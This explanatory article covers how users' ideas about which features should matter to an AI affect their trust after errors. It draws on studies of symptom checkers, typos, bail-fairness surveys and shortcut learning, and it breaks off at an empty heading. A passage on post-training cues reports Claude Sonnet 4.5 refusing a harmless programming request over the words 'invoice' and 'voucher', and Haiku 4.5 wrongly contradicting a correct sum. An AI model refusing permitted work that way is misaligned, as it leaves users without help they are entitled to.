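# How users' ideas of what should matter to an AI shape their trust after it fails

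## What does it mean for an AI to fail because of something that should not matter?

People who use an AI system usually have some idea of what ought to affect its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract expects the summary to depend on the clauses, not the font. Most users don't spell out these ideas until an answer goes against them. Researchers have not settled whether such an answer reduces users' trust more than an ordinary mistake would, and much of the evidence is indirect.

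Suppose patients can text their symptoms to a program, called a symptom checker, that advises them to rest at home, see a doctor, or call an ambulance. In one month, it makes two mistakes. A man writes that he has been tired for some weeks, has lost weight, and feels dizzy when he stands up. The checker advises rest, but he has Addison's disease, a rare failure of the adrenal glands whose early signs resemble those of many more common illnesses. A woman writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. The checker again advises rest, but she has a blood clot. She later notices that she typed "swolen". When she corrects the spelling and resends the message, the checker advises her to see a doctor the same day.

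If both patients lose two days before treatment and both recover, the two mistakes are equal in number and in harm. Yet many people would feel that they had learned something about the checker from the typo that the missed disease had not shown them. A good doctor might have overlooked Addison's disease, but no doctor would change her mind about a leg because of a missing letter. The typo example is realistic. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that typos in patients' messages shifted the treatment advice of a group of language models that included GPT-4.

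### Folk theories and mental models

A folk theory is a user's informal, often incomplete account of how a system works and what drives its outputs. In *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) follow French and Hancock and define it as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what the person thinks about the system and does with it. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) points out that these theories shape how people use a system, whether or not they are accurate.

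A mental model is the internal picture a person uses to predict what a particular system will do. It need not describe how the system works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls anyone can use without knowing the thermodynamic cycle. But a mental model must let the person work out what the system would do if an input were different.

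Mental models and folk theories overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. A mental model can be tested fairly strictly by asking a person to predict the system's next outputs and counting how many predictions are correct. Folk theories are looser and broader, and may include beliefs about the motives of the people who built the system. Popowski and colleagues note that users tend to fall back on folk theories when a system is too complex for a working model. Alvarado and colleagues avoided the term "mental model" because the YouTube viewers they interviewed could not test a model of the recommendations, and no full public description of the system existed to check one against.

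The woman with the clot might have a folk theory that the checker goes by the symptoms, as a nurse on a telephone line would, and that its makers set it to be cautious because they fear lawsuits. Her mental model is a set of expectations about how its advice will change. Adding a fever should make the advice more urgent, but adding "thank you" at the end or misspelling a word should not affect it. The error caused by the typo contradicts one of these expectations and is hard to reconcile with her theory. The missed Addison's disease is consistent with both, since the nurse could have missed it too.

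Much of the research on folk theories has dealt with social media feeds and recommendations, where a wrong guess about the system does little harm. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous cars, contrasts these with settings where safety depends on the system. Users' safety also depends on symptom checkers.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude or belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's output, choosing it over an alternative or paying for it. The distinction goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this account, beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and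 the user acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the system can interfere along the way.

Attitude and behaviour can therefore differ in either direction. After her experience with the typo, the woman may think poorly of the checker and still consult it on a Sunday night, when her doctor's surgery is closed. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls such cases "reliance without trust". *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes the opposite case, a driver who says they trust the navigation system's choice of route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. Its explanation is that people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and this determines whether they are willing to depend on the system. Some researchers, following a definition by Mayer, Davis and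 Schoorman, also call that willingness "trust", which causes some of the confusion in the literature.

Researchers measure the two things with different instruments. For trust they use questionnaires; one common scale has twelve items, which a researcher can combine into a single score. For reliance they watch what people do. One measure is the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the system's:

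weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a patient first puts the chance that he needs a doctor at 20%, the checker gives 80%, and he then settles on 50%, he has moved 30 of the 60 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it fully.

How a study measures trust affects what it can conclude. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments meant to measure trust in AI. In one, the researchers counted how often people followed the AI's prediction; in the other, they gave people a survey. A researcher with only survey answers may wrongly infer that people will use the system, and one with only behavioural data may wrongly infer that they trust it.

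Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines. They argue that trusting someone means accepting that he could betray you, and that an object cannot betray anybody, so people can only rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues also report a middle position, that "trust" is the right word when people attribute intentions to the AI. The objection has less force against trust in the thin sense of expecting good performance, which a person can have towards a bridge.

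Appropriate reliance means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so more trust or reliance is not better in itself. People can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They warn that trust scores are a poor guide to it, since people may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

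Final decisions can mislead in the same way. If a patient already meant to see a doctor and the checker advises it, we learn little from his visit about whether he relied on the checker. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review therefore record the person's own judgement before the advice arrives. About half of the 22 also measure how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who began right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. By this standard, whether the woman should delete the checker after the typo error depends on how good its advice is on her other messages and on what she would consult instead.

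### Four kinds of failure that look alike

An ordinary error, such as the missed Addison's disease, is a wrong output that the user can attribute to the difficulty or ambiguity of the case. People who discuss AI mistakes contrast ordinary errors with several other kinds of failure, often without distinguishing those kinds from one another.

An easy-task error is a wrong output on a case that nearly all people get right. The checker would make one if it told a man with crushing chest pain spreading down his left arm to rest. The idea is familiar from research on automatic detectors. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), for example, refers to earlier work on "easy misses".

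An unreasonable error is a wrong output that few reasonable people would have produced from the same input. Almost every error on an easy task is unreasonable, because few people get an easy case wrong at all. An error on a hard task can also be unreasonable. Addison's disease is hard to spot, and plenty of people would wrongly advise the man to rest, but hardly anyone would tell him to put a splint on his wrist.

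Anyone can recognise these two kinds from the message, the reply and a sense of what people would have said. An irrelevant-feature failure, by contrast, is defined by its cause. It is a wrong output caused by a feature that the user considers irrelevant. The "swolen" error is the clearest example. Most people would see nothing odd in the misspelt message and its reply, since many friends would also have told the woman to rest a sore leg after a flight. She can discover the fault only by comparing that reply with the one to the corrected message. An irrelevant-feature failure can therefore go unnoticed because the output looks reasonable. It can also be an easy-task error, as it would be if a typo had made the advice on the crushing chest pain wrong. But the checker might also get the chest pain wrong with no irrelevant feature involved, by giving the right symptoms too little weight.

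Finally, a prohibited feature is one that the user thinks the system must not use, usually for moral or legal reasons. Race in a bail decision is a standard example. Suppose the checker gives less urgent advice to people with postcodes in poor districts. One user objects that a postcode has nothing to do with a leg, so for her the feature is both irrelevant and prohibited. Another accepts that rates of illness differ between districts and that a postcode may well improve the prediction, but he still thinks the system must not use it. He would object even where the advice was correct.

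Typos seem to be the reverse case, irrelevant but morally harmless, though the distinction is not sharp. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typos partly to imitate the writing of patients with limited English, and a checker that serves such patients worse is unfair to them.

Specialists mix these complaints too. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers on "spurious" correlations. In statistics, the term means correlations that are not causal, but only 12 of the papers relied on that definition. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was to patterns that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere, which many researchers call shortcuts. In 104 papers the objection was that the feature had no relevance to the task, in 80 that its use did harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers raised several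 of these objections.

### Irrelevant in whose view?

Here, "irrelevant" means irrelevant in the user's view, which may be mistaken. Garbled spelling, for example, can be a sign of a stroke. *Aphasic Dystextia as Presenting Feature of Ischemic Stroke in a Pediatric Patient* (Lakhotia, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2016) describes a 17-year-old girl who woke with a clumsy right hand and could not form coherent sentences. Her mother asked her to text instead, and the message was as garbled as her speech. A brain scan pointed to a stroke. Doctors call this sign dystextia, and the report lists seven earlier cases, most of them strokes. The timing of key presses may also be informative. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* reviews 41 studies of it, 25 of them on Parkinson's disease.

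None of this justifies the checker's advice in the example. One missing letter does not make a message incoherent. Autocorrect and drink also garble texts, so the physicians advise looking for a departure from the person's usual way of writing. A checker that had detected dystextia would also have made its advice more urgent, but this one made it less urgent. Still, a user would be wrong to think that spelling can never matter to a medical judgement.

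A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night could help predict the tide, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the phase of the moon. A user who sees no causal link may call such a feature irrelevant and be surprised at how well it predicts the outcome.

Even experts have trouble establishing that a feature carries no information. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how medical advice from language models changes with a patient's tone and gender cues. It examined whether the models changed their recommendations in cases where most physicians did not, without trying to prove that each rewording was clinically uninformative. This is a test of sensitivity, the degree to which a model's output changes when a given feature of the input changes. Here, calling a feature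 irrelevant means that a user believes it should not matter. A user can believe this whether or not the feature carries information and whether or not the model is sensitive to it.

### The question with everything else held equal

Does the perceived cause of an error change how much trust users lose when errors are equal in number and severity?

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of people each watch the checker handle twenty messages. It gets nineteen right and fails on the message about the calf, with the same bad advice and the same two-day delay in both groups. One group then reads that early clots are hard to tell from strained muscles, while the other reads that the checker would have given the right advice if the message had not been missing a letter. Everyone rates their trust before and after, and the measure is the typo group's drop in trust minus the other group's.

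Each part of this set-up rules out another explanation for a loss of trust. The error rates have to match because, in practice, a checker that fails on typos might err far more often than one that misses only rare diseases, and users have good reason to trust a checker less when they see more errors. The errors also need equally serious consequences, since worse consequences could also reduce trust. Both groups see the same message so that the cases are equally difficult. Otherwise, users might lose trust because the checker failed on an easy case, not because a typo caused the failure. The comparison also has to be with an ordinary error rather than a flawless record, because people who have seen an algorithm err often choose a human over it even when the algorithm performs better, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

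The relevant cause is the one the user perceives, because users rarely see why a system went wrong. The woman found out only because she sent her message twice. Other people rely on an on-screen explanation, a news story or their own guess, any of which may be wrong. A user who wrongly blames a typo has, as far as she can tell, the same reason to lose trust as one who blames it correctly.

A larger drop in trust in the typo group would show how people react, but not whether their reaction is justified. It would also measure only their attitude towards the checker. Reliance, meaning whether the same people would follow the checker's next piece of advice, would have to be measured separately.

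## Where do people's ideas of what should matter to an AI come from?

The woman who typed "swolen" had probably never asked herself whether spelling should affect a symptom checker. But she knew how a nurse reads a message, may have used chatbots that coped with her typing, had heard people describe AI, and had some sense of what is fair to patients. Researchers have studied all four sources, though unevenly. They have mostly asked what people think an AI is or can do, and rarely which features of a case people think should count, so the link between these sources and people's ideas about irrelevant features is often inferred.

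### What matters to people

Someone who can solve university physics problems can usually do school arithmetic, but their skill in physics doesn't predict their knowledge of Japanese literature. People know many such patterns about one another. Human projection is the assumption that whatever predicts human performance also predicts an AI's.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer of a language model to other questions. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers recorded the difference:

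change in belief = estimate after seeing the other answer − estimate before

A respondent who goes from 70% to 50% after seeing a mistake has a change of −20 points. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, because they did not think one answer had any bearing on the other. The revisions they did make followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would revise the estimate. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that did not, BERT ranked the first higher 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right reached 60%, and one that also used whether both questions came from the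 same task reached 69%. People must therefore respond to something in the questions beyond their subject, and it must be much the same thing for different people.

People seem to base their expectations of an AI partly on how difficult a question is. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours affects what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer hardly does. One respondent explained their reaction by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". The second reason looks closer to the old idea that computers are good at mathematics than to projection from humans, many of whom find it hard.

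Anyone who generalises from one question to another treats the differences between them as unimportant. In one pair of puzzles, football teammates swap positions and the reader has to say who ends up where. The puzzles differ in little more than the positions and the player asked about. Respondents who saw a correct answer to one became more confident about the other, which Llama-2, a model from 2023, got wrong. Nobody asked them whether the position names should matter, but their estimates imply that they thought not.

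The evidence that people learned these rules from dealing with other people is thinner. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers by language models with answers by humans, without telling respondents which were which. Respondents predicted the humans' performance better. When they were more confident that a human would get the next question right, the human more often did, but this relation was less clear for language models. One would expect this if people judge by rules that fit humans, but respondents who did not know whether they were judging a machine could not have applied a separate rule for machines, even if they had one. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux offer more direct evidence for human projection.

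Such rules can mislead people especially about a capable model. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's expectations of eight models, then scored how well those expectations would match the models' successes and failures. GPT-4 scored highest for a user who hands over a question when at least 50% sure of a correct answer. It scored lowest for a user who insists on being 99% sure, for whom an unforeseen mistake weighs much more, though the gap was small (0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.392 for the top model). The researchers attribute the low score to GPT-4's good answers, which made people too confident about questions that it then got wrong.

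### What people infer from use

Using a system can correct the expectations people bring to it, or add new ones. Researchers studied this with social media feeds before they turned to chatbots. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) takes the idea of a folk theory partly from DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, who wrote in 2017 about Twitter users' resistance to a change in their feed's algorithm. Unlike people using a feed, chatbot users can easily reword a question and compare the replies, as the woman with the clot did.

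*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which lay people discussed generative AI chatbots. The participants formed theories about chatbots by reasoning back from what happened when they used one, interpreting terms such as "machine learning", and drawing analogies with familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used the chatbots.

Failures seem to prompt much of users' reasoning. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle, based on interviews in 2025 with 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. A student notices a risk when the model fails, for example by inventing a fact. The student then finds a remedy, perhaps checking answers routinely or wording prompts differently, and then a reason to carry on despite the remaining risk. The next failure restarts the cycle, and the student's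 mental model develops along the way.

The students also switched between treating the model as an instrument and as something like a person, depending on the risk involved. Viana and colleagues connect this with research on forgiveness. People who see a system as a social actor, capable of missteps, can forgive an error that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable it is. If that is right, a user who thinks of the checker as a tired nurse could lose less trust in it after the same typo error than one who thinks of it as an instrument.

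Using an AI also teaches people what is normal for it, and they may come to accept that behaviour. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed replies that broke strong norms, such as a chatbot pretending to have authority, but often passed over flattery and wordiness as ordinary chatbot behaviour. Someone used to getting fuller answers to polite questions might likewise stop thinking that politeness should make no difference.

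Using AI does not seem to teach people much about how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" and 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the answer the paper counts as correct, which is guessing the next words from learned patterns. Among regular users, 27% chose that answer. Knowing how AI works may still help people judge what it can do. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that those who knew more about how generative AI works judged its abilities more accurately, though this correlation doesn't show that their knowledge was the reason.

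The reanalysis is a little unfair to the 45%. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions because how a model learns doesn't fully describe the product built around it, and many such products do retrieve documents before they answer. Still, imagining a database leads to different expectations from imagining a reader who understands the sentence. Someone who imagines a database may think the checker is badly made, but she can explain the "swolen" error, since a misspelt word can fail to match an entry. Someone who imagines a reader has no such explanation.

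### What people hear about AI

People also adopt ready-made theories. "Stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as shorthand for arguments of limited scope, and in Lin's account they became folk theories when people repeated them as general descriptions of language models. Experts do this too, and "folk" here refers to the kind of explanation, regardless of who gives it.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested whether a short message can change what people believe. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different version of a video about language models, just under five minutes long, and the fourth watched nothing. The versions had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data. They differed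 in one section, which presented the models as machines, explaining the mechanism that generates text; as tools, describing the tasks they suit; or as companions that have intentions. These three presentations follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining behaviour by physical workings, by purpose and by intention.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group's average was 2.76, against 2.40 for the rest. It gave higher ratings for cognitive (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62), while all groups rated physiological capacities close to the minimum. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. The machine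 and tool videos did not noticeably change these ratings. Although the companion group saw the models as more human-like, it trusted their outputs less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77).

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but participants in every group gave the same answer as Theta about three times in four, with no significant difference between groups. The groups differed only on the contradictory responses. Participants as a whole agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% in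 the machine group.

A short video changed what people said about language models more than how they used them, and the researchers measured only its immediate effect. They also did not ask viewers which features of a question should affect a model's answer. A viewer who believes a model has understanding might expect it to ignore a typo, but that is a guess.

### What people consider unfair to use

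Moral and legal norms apply more directly to features, and researchers have asked people about the features themselves. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend. Respondents read that judges in a Florida county use such a program to help decide who can go free on bail before trial. They then rated how fair it is to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS considers. The table gives the results for the 196 respondents recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online work. The remaining answers in each row were neutral.

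| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
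| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

None of the ten features is race or gender, yet most respondents objected to five of them. To find out why, the researchers also asked respondents to rate each feature on eight properties. Five were whether the feature is relevant to the decision, whether it can be assessed reliably, whether it is private, whether the defendant can change it by choice, and whether it can cause him to breach bail. The other three concerned vicious cycles, harm to legally protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group can cause the feature.

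Relevance had by far the strongest link with fairness. For each extra point of relevance on the seven-point scale, the odds that a respondent would call the feature fair were 2.47 times as high. The next strongest property, causing the outcome, multiplied the odds by 1.29. The two properties that concern protected groups had no significant link with fairness. So people who call a feature such as school grades unfair may largely be objecting that it has nothing to do with the case. In practice, irrelevant and prohibited features therefore overlap more than their definitions suggest. This result does not carry over to race, which the survey left out. People may well object to the use of race even where it predicts the outcome.

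The respondents disagreed a good deal, mostly about facts such as whether a feature causes people to breach bail, but they seem to have weighed the properties in similar ways. A single statistical model predicted about 88% of the fairness judgements in the table's sample from the respondents' own ratings of the properties. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that better data on causes could bring people closer together. The correlations also allow a less hopeful reading, in which someone who dislikes the question about friends' arrests may call it irrelevant because he already thinks it unfair. The survey did not show respondents a program that had gone wrong because of such a feature, though a separate bail study examined reactions to an AI's use of desired and prohibited features.

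### How shared and how stable are these theories?

Americans picture AI in many different ways. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample for the best metaphor for how AI works, and sorted 11,790 answers into 20 main groups. The largest groups were "tool" and "brain", which each made up 10%, followed by "search engine" at 9%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to choose human-like metaphors. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found four mental models in 21 interviews.

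Offering a ready-made answer in a survey probably makes a theory look more common than it is. "Search engine" and "library" together made up 14% of the metaphors, whereas 45% of the Searchlight respondents picked the database when the survey offered it, though the questions and dates also differed.

People who picture AI differently may still agree about particular features. Vafa and colleagues could predict fairly well which questions people would connect, although their respondents must have varied in how they imagined a language model. A user who compares AI to a brain and one who compares it to a calculator can both assume that the names of football positions make no difference. In the bail survey, however, respondents agreed almost unanimously on only two features, both of which they thought fair to use. None of these studies measured how many people would call spelling irrelevant to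 medical advice.

The public's picture of AI has changed within a year or two. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of human-like metaphors in the samples of Cheng and colleagues rose by 34%. A program counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" suited the sentence better than "it", as with "AI is a teacher". The metaphors also became warmer but implied 8% less competence. Chen and colleagues later found a similar decline. On the ten capacities they measured both times, ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed.

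Both comparisons are between different groups of people, so they cannot show how long any one person keeps a theory, but there are signs that it may not be long. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, a few minutes with a poor model, Theta, undid part of what the companion video had suggested. Participants who had watched that video rated the model's cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they had already worked through Theta's responses, half of which contradicted themselves, and at 5.83 if they had not yet seen them. In the tool group, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33.

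### Do people invent their theories for the interviewer?

Researchers usually learn a person's theory by asking for it. Someone who has no theory may make one up to be polite or because the question implies they should have one. If so, the studies would record what people can say about AI when pressed, which may not be what guides them when they use it.

One precaution is to ask people during or just after use. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while solving tasks with ChatGPT, and the interviewer then asked how they thought it generates responses. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues built a language-model interviewer that questioned thousands of users directly after a chat. This timing helps against forgetting but does less to prevent invented answers, since a direct question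 about how ChatGPT works still encourages people who had never thought about it to come up with a theory.

Cheng and colleagues asked for metaphors because self-reports can mislead in another way. People often treat computers as social beings without realising it, and deny that they see them as human-like. A metaphor may reveal more than a direct answer, but the participants still had to think of one on request.

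Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked whether asking about fairness had influenced how people rated the properties of features. In a pilot survey that did not mention fairness, the ratings had almost the same distribution as in the main survey, so the fairness question had not distorted them much. However, people could still have formed their ratings on the spot in both surveys.

Vafa and colleagues largely avoided the problem by asking people for predictions and inferring their rules from those. The answers were not arbitrary, since BERT could predict which questions would change respondents' minds. But people can answer predictably even when they form the answer on the spot. Someone who has never considered whether a chemistry mistake bears on biology can work it out from general ideas that most people share.

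The objection is strongest against claims about standing beliefs, for example that a certain share of the public thinks of AI as a database. It matters less for trust after a failure. If the woman with the clot could see at once that a missing letter should not change medical advice, that idea could affect her trust even though she had only just formed it. Experiments on such errors do face a version of the problem, because telling participants that a typo caused the mistake may also suggest that they ought to mind. Asking the same people some weeks earlier which features should matter would help separate their own views from the suggestion.

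## Do AI systems really depend on features that people consider irrelevant?

Many AI systems do depend on features that people consider irrelevant. For example, a patient may think that spelling should not affect medical advice. It wouldn't affect a good nurse's advice, but the way developers train models does not ensure the same for a symptom checker. The strength of this dependence varies a lot with the feature and the model, and some of the most dramatic figures are for models that newer ones replaced long ago.

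### How a model learns a shortcut

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass. Developers train a model to recognise cows by showing it many labelled photographs and adjusting it to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Responding to grass helps the model match the labels, so training strengthens that response. The developers then test the model on photographs they held back at random from the same collection. Most of those cows also stand on grass, so the model scores well. The fault shows only when the model misses a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach.

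*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and the network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. The paper calls a rule like this a shortcut.

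Collecting more data does not reliably help, because a larger dataset will also show most cows on grass. Animals can have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these rats were using the smell of the paint instead.

### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The label "pneumonia" appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so anyone who could tell where an X-ray came from could guess the diagnosis fairly well.

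The images made that easy. A second network, which the researchers trained to name the hospital instead of the disease, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The researchers scored the pneumonia network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, the network scored 0.931. But a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. When the researchers tested each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't improve the ranking, the network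 scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

Even after the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, the network ranked the Indiana patients far better than chance, and no worse than those of either training hospital, so the drop does not mean that it ignored the lungs. To isolate the effect of the hospital, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall and only the split between the hospitals differed. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger link between hospital and disease therefore made the network look better in the usual test but perform worse elsewhere, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed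 pneumonia.

The markings did carry some information about the patient, because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A doctor looking for pneumonia in the lungs would still disregard the markings. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021), a study of X-rays for COVID-19, uses this kind of human judgement to define a confounding feature as one that "a person would clearly rule out". *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on images from a single region also did poorly elsewhere, though the researchers had expected those images to cause less trouble.

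### Cues that chatbots pick up in training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use examples to teach it when to answer, refuse, write code or correct the user, a stage called post-training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that these examples come in separate batches, each with accidental patterns. If the requests for code in one batch happen to be unusually formal, the model may later respond to formal language with code nobody asked for.

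Researchers found this kind of behaviour in models from late 2025. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." GPT-5.1 wrote a computer program in response to a few everyday sentences about what to do if it rains or snows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher".

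Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search that concentrates on the kinds of prompt that fail, so its counts are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. At the end of the search for unwarranted contradictions, 52% of the prompts it had collected for Haiku 4.5 produced one, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. When the researchers reworded the top prompts in 20 ways each and collected 100 answers to every version, the average failure rate generally stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures were not accidents of a single run. The researchers could not observe which feature set off a failure in the commercial models, but they traced many of Tülu 3's failures to particular patterns in its training data, which its developers have published.

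### Counting how often the answer flips

Nobody needs the training data to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature. A researcher can change that feature, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the output changes:

flip rate = number of cases in which the output changes / number of cases

Suppose a researcher collects 200 correctly spelt messages to the symptom checker, records whether it advises rest or a doctor, and then sends each message again with one typo. The advice changes in 24 cases, a flip rate of 12%. That figure is too high as a measure of the typo's effect. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even an identical message can get different advice the second time. The researcher therefore also resends the 200 messages unchanged, and the advice changes in 10 cases, or 5%. The difference estimates what the typos add:

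excess flip rate = 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points

In their 2025 study of patients' messages, Gourabathina and colleagues asked each model for several answers to each unaltered message and used the disagreement among those answers as the baseline to subtract.

A flip rate measures how often the advice changes, not whether it gets better or worse. If 12 of the 24 changes turned right advice into wrong and the other 12 did the reverse, the checker's accuracy would not change. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice that 12 patients got worse advice because of a typo. Similarly, in the 2025 study, overall accuracy on the written messages did not change, although the advice often did.

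### Mistaking chance for a cause

The woman with the blood clot blamed the typo after sending her message only twice. If her message was a borderline case, for which the checker advises rest half the time and a doctor half the time regardless of spelling, she would have had a one in four chance of getting "rest" for the first version and "a doctor" for the second.

In the worked example, about 10 of the 24 changes would have been expected without any typo, so a user who blamed the typo each time would be wrong in roughly four cases out of ten. Resending both versions several times would help show whether the typo mattered, though few patients will do this. If ten tries with "swolen" gave "rest" nine times and ten tries with "swollen" gave it once, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

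Random variation also seems to be concentrated in certain cases. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports a test that ran each message 100 times through gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Most parts of the model's answers were either always right or always wrong, and a few varied. The test used a single prompt, but if the pattern is general, most users will see a consistent model and a few will see an erratic one.

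Researchers can also mistake chance for an effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 25 language models did worse on school maths problems when the names and numbers were changed, and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. Half of these cases were explained by the new problems' larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic slightly harder even though the original researchers had meant to vary only details that should not matter.

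### Formatting

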